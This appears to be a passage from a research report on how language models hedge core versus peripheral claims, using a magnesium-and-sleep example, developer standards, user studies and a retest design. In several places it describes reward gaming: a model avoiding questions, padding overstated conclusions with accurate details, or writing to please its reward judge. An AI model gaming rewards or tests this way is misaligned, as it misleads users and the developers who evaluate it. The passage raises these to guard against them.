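With equal weights, removing the four peripheral hedges raises the reward more than correcting the two core claims, which are about sleep and answer the question. Removing the hedges raises it from 0.60 to 0.77, even though the core claims are as overstated as before and the answer now has no hedges. With group weights, correcting the core claims raises the reward more. Adding ten more well-worded facts about nuts would also raise the equally weighted reward, but the core claims would still count for half of the group-weighted reward.

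Both rewards are highest when the model makes both changes, so the weights matter only because training stops before reaching that point and because core claims are often harder to correct. A model could avoid the weighted reward's penalty by never answering the question, so the developer would have to reward answering as well. The developer would also have to check the labels for core claims, because the weighting makes errors in them count for more.

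### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two large developers have written standards that rule out selective hedging in principle. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and not to convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious model. A model that sincerely believed the advertisements could convey its confidence accurately without basing it on evidence and sound reasoning.

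Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, a model should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and should specify which part of the answer is uncertain where that helps. This comes close to requiring hedges on core claims, since doubt about whether magnesium works could change whether someone buys it, while doubt about leafy greens would change very little. The first version, from 2024, also ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did the opposite for wrong answers, ranking confident ones above hedged ones.

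These documents describe what the companies want. The low faithfulness scores in section 7 suggest that models, including OpenAI's, don't reliably do it.

### What it costs to hedge the main point

A hedge on a core claim makes an answer less useful to someone who has to make a decision. Someone who can't sleep wants to know whether to buy the tablets, and "possibly" doesn't help them decide. The hedge does the most harm when the claim is right, as with the correct moves that people rejected in the puzzle game from section 2. A developer who tells a model to hedge all its main points will therefore make many good answers less useful.

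Hedges that follow the evidence help people see which answers to use. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which an AI agent suggested answers, half of them wrong. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. When the agent sounded sure only of its right answers, players made the correct choice 97% of the time.

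Two other groups saw five answers with miscalibrated wording during the first 20 of 50 rounds. Players whose agent hedged right answers chose correctly 66% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and 98% once the wording was calibrated. Players whose agent sounded sure of wrong answers chose correctly 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds, but only 86% afterward. Needless hedges were therefore more harmful at first, but the harm from false certainty lasted longer. Each group had only 25 people, and real hedges never match the accuracy of the answers this closely.

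In the evaluation by Goren and colleagues, people and model judges also generally preferred the less specific answers to the originals, though the strength of this preference depended on which model wrote the answers.

The advice can also be firmer than the claim behind it (section 5). If the model says that magnesium tablets may not work but are cheap, the person knows enough to decide whether to try them.

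### The magnesium answer, rewritten

The version below keeps all six claims and moves the doubt to the two that need it.

> Magnesium may help with sleep, but the evidence is weak. (1) It may help people fall asleep faster. In two small trials, older adults who took it fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner than people on a placebo, but the trials had serious weaknesses. (2) It may also improve sleep quality slightly, though the trials had conflicting results. (3) Nuts and leafy greens are good sources of magnesium. (4) Large doses can cause diarrhoea. (5) Magnesium plays a part in muscle function. (6) Supplements are risky for people with kidney disease, because magnesium leaves the body mainly through the kidneys.

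It is nearly twice as long as the original, and most of the extra words explain why claims 1 and 2 are uncertain. An editor would probably cut claim 5, which has nothing to do with the question, and move claim 6 nearer the top.

Raters might give the two hedged claims a confidence of 0.45, because the answer also explains what is wrong with the trials. The core gap would then be +0.10, and the selective-hedging score would fall from 0.90 to 0.05. If they gave 0.60, the rating for "may" alone, the score would be 0.20. The tester should leave the report of what happened in the two trials out of the core average. It is a separate claim with strong evidence, and including it would let a model improve its score by surrounding an overstated conclusion with accurate details.

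### The retest

One good answer about magnesium proves little, especially if the developer used that question while working on the fix. The developer should retest with new questions on other subjects, asking each one several times both before and after the change. Raters should not know which version gave which answer. A model that supplied rewards during training should not judge the results, because the trained model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly.

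The average core gap should fall towards zero on questions where the core claim has weak evidence. Where the core claim is well supported, as in the question about stomach upsets, the model should still state it plainly. If expressed confidence falls by the same amount on both kinds of question, the model has only learned to hedge its main point regardless of the evidence. The tester should also count how often the model now avoids the question, drops a core claim or uses vague phrases like "some people", since each of these lowers the gap without informing the reader.

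The evidence and role tests from section 8 can then show whether the hedges depend on the strength of the evidence rather than the claim's role in the answer. The repaired model should drop the "may" from claim 1 when it is given a summary of ten large, careful trials. It should put the "may" back when it is given the two small trials, whether the question is about sleep or stomach upsets.
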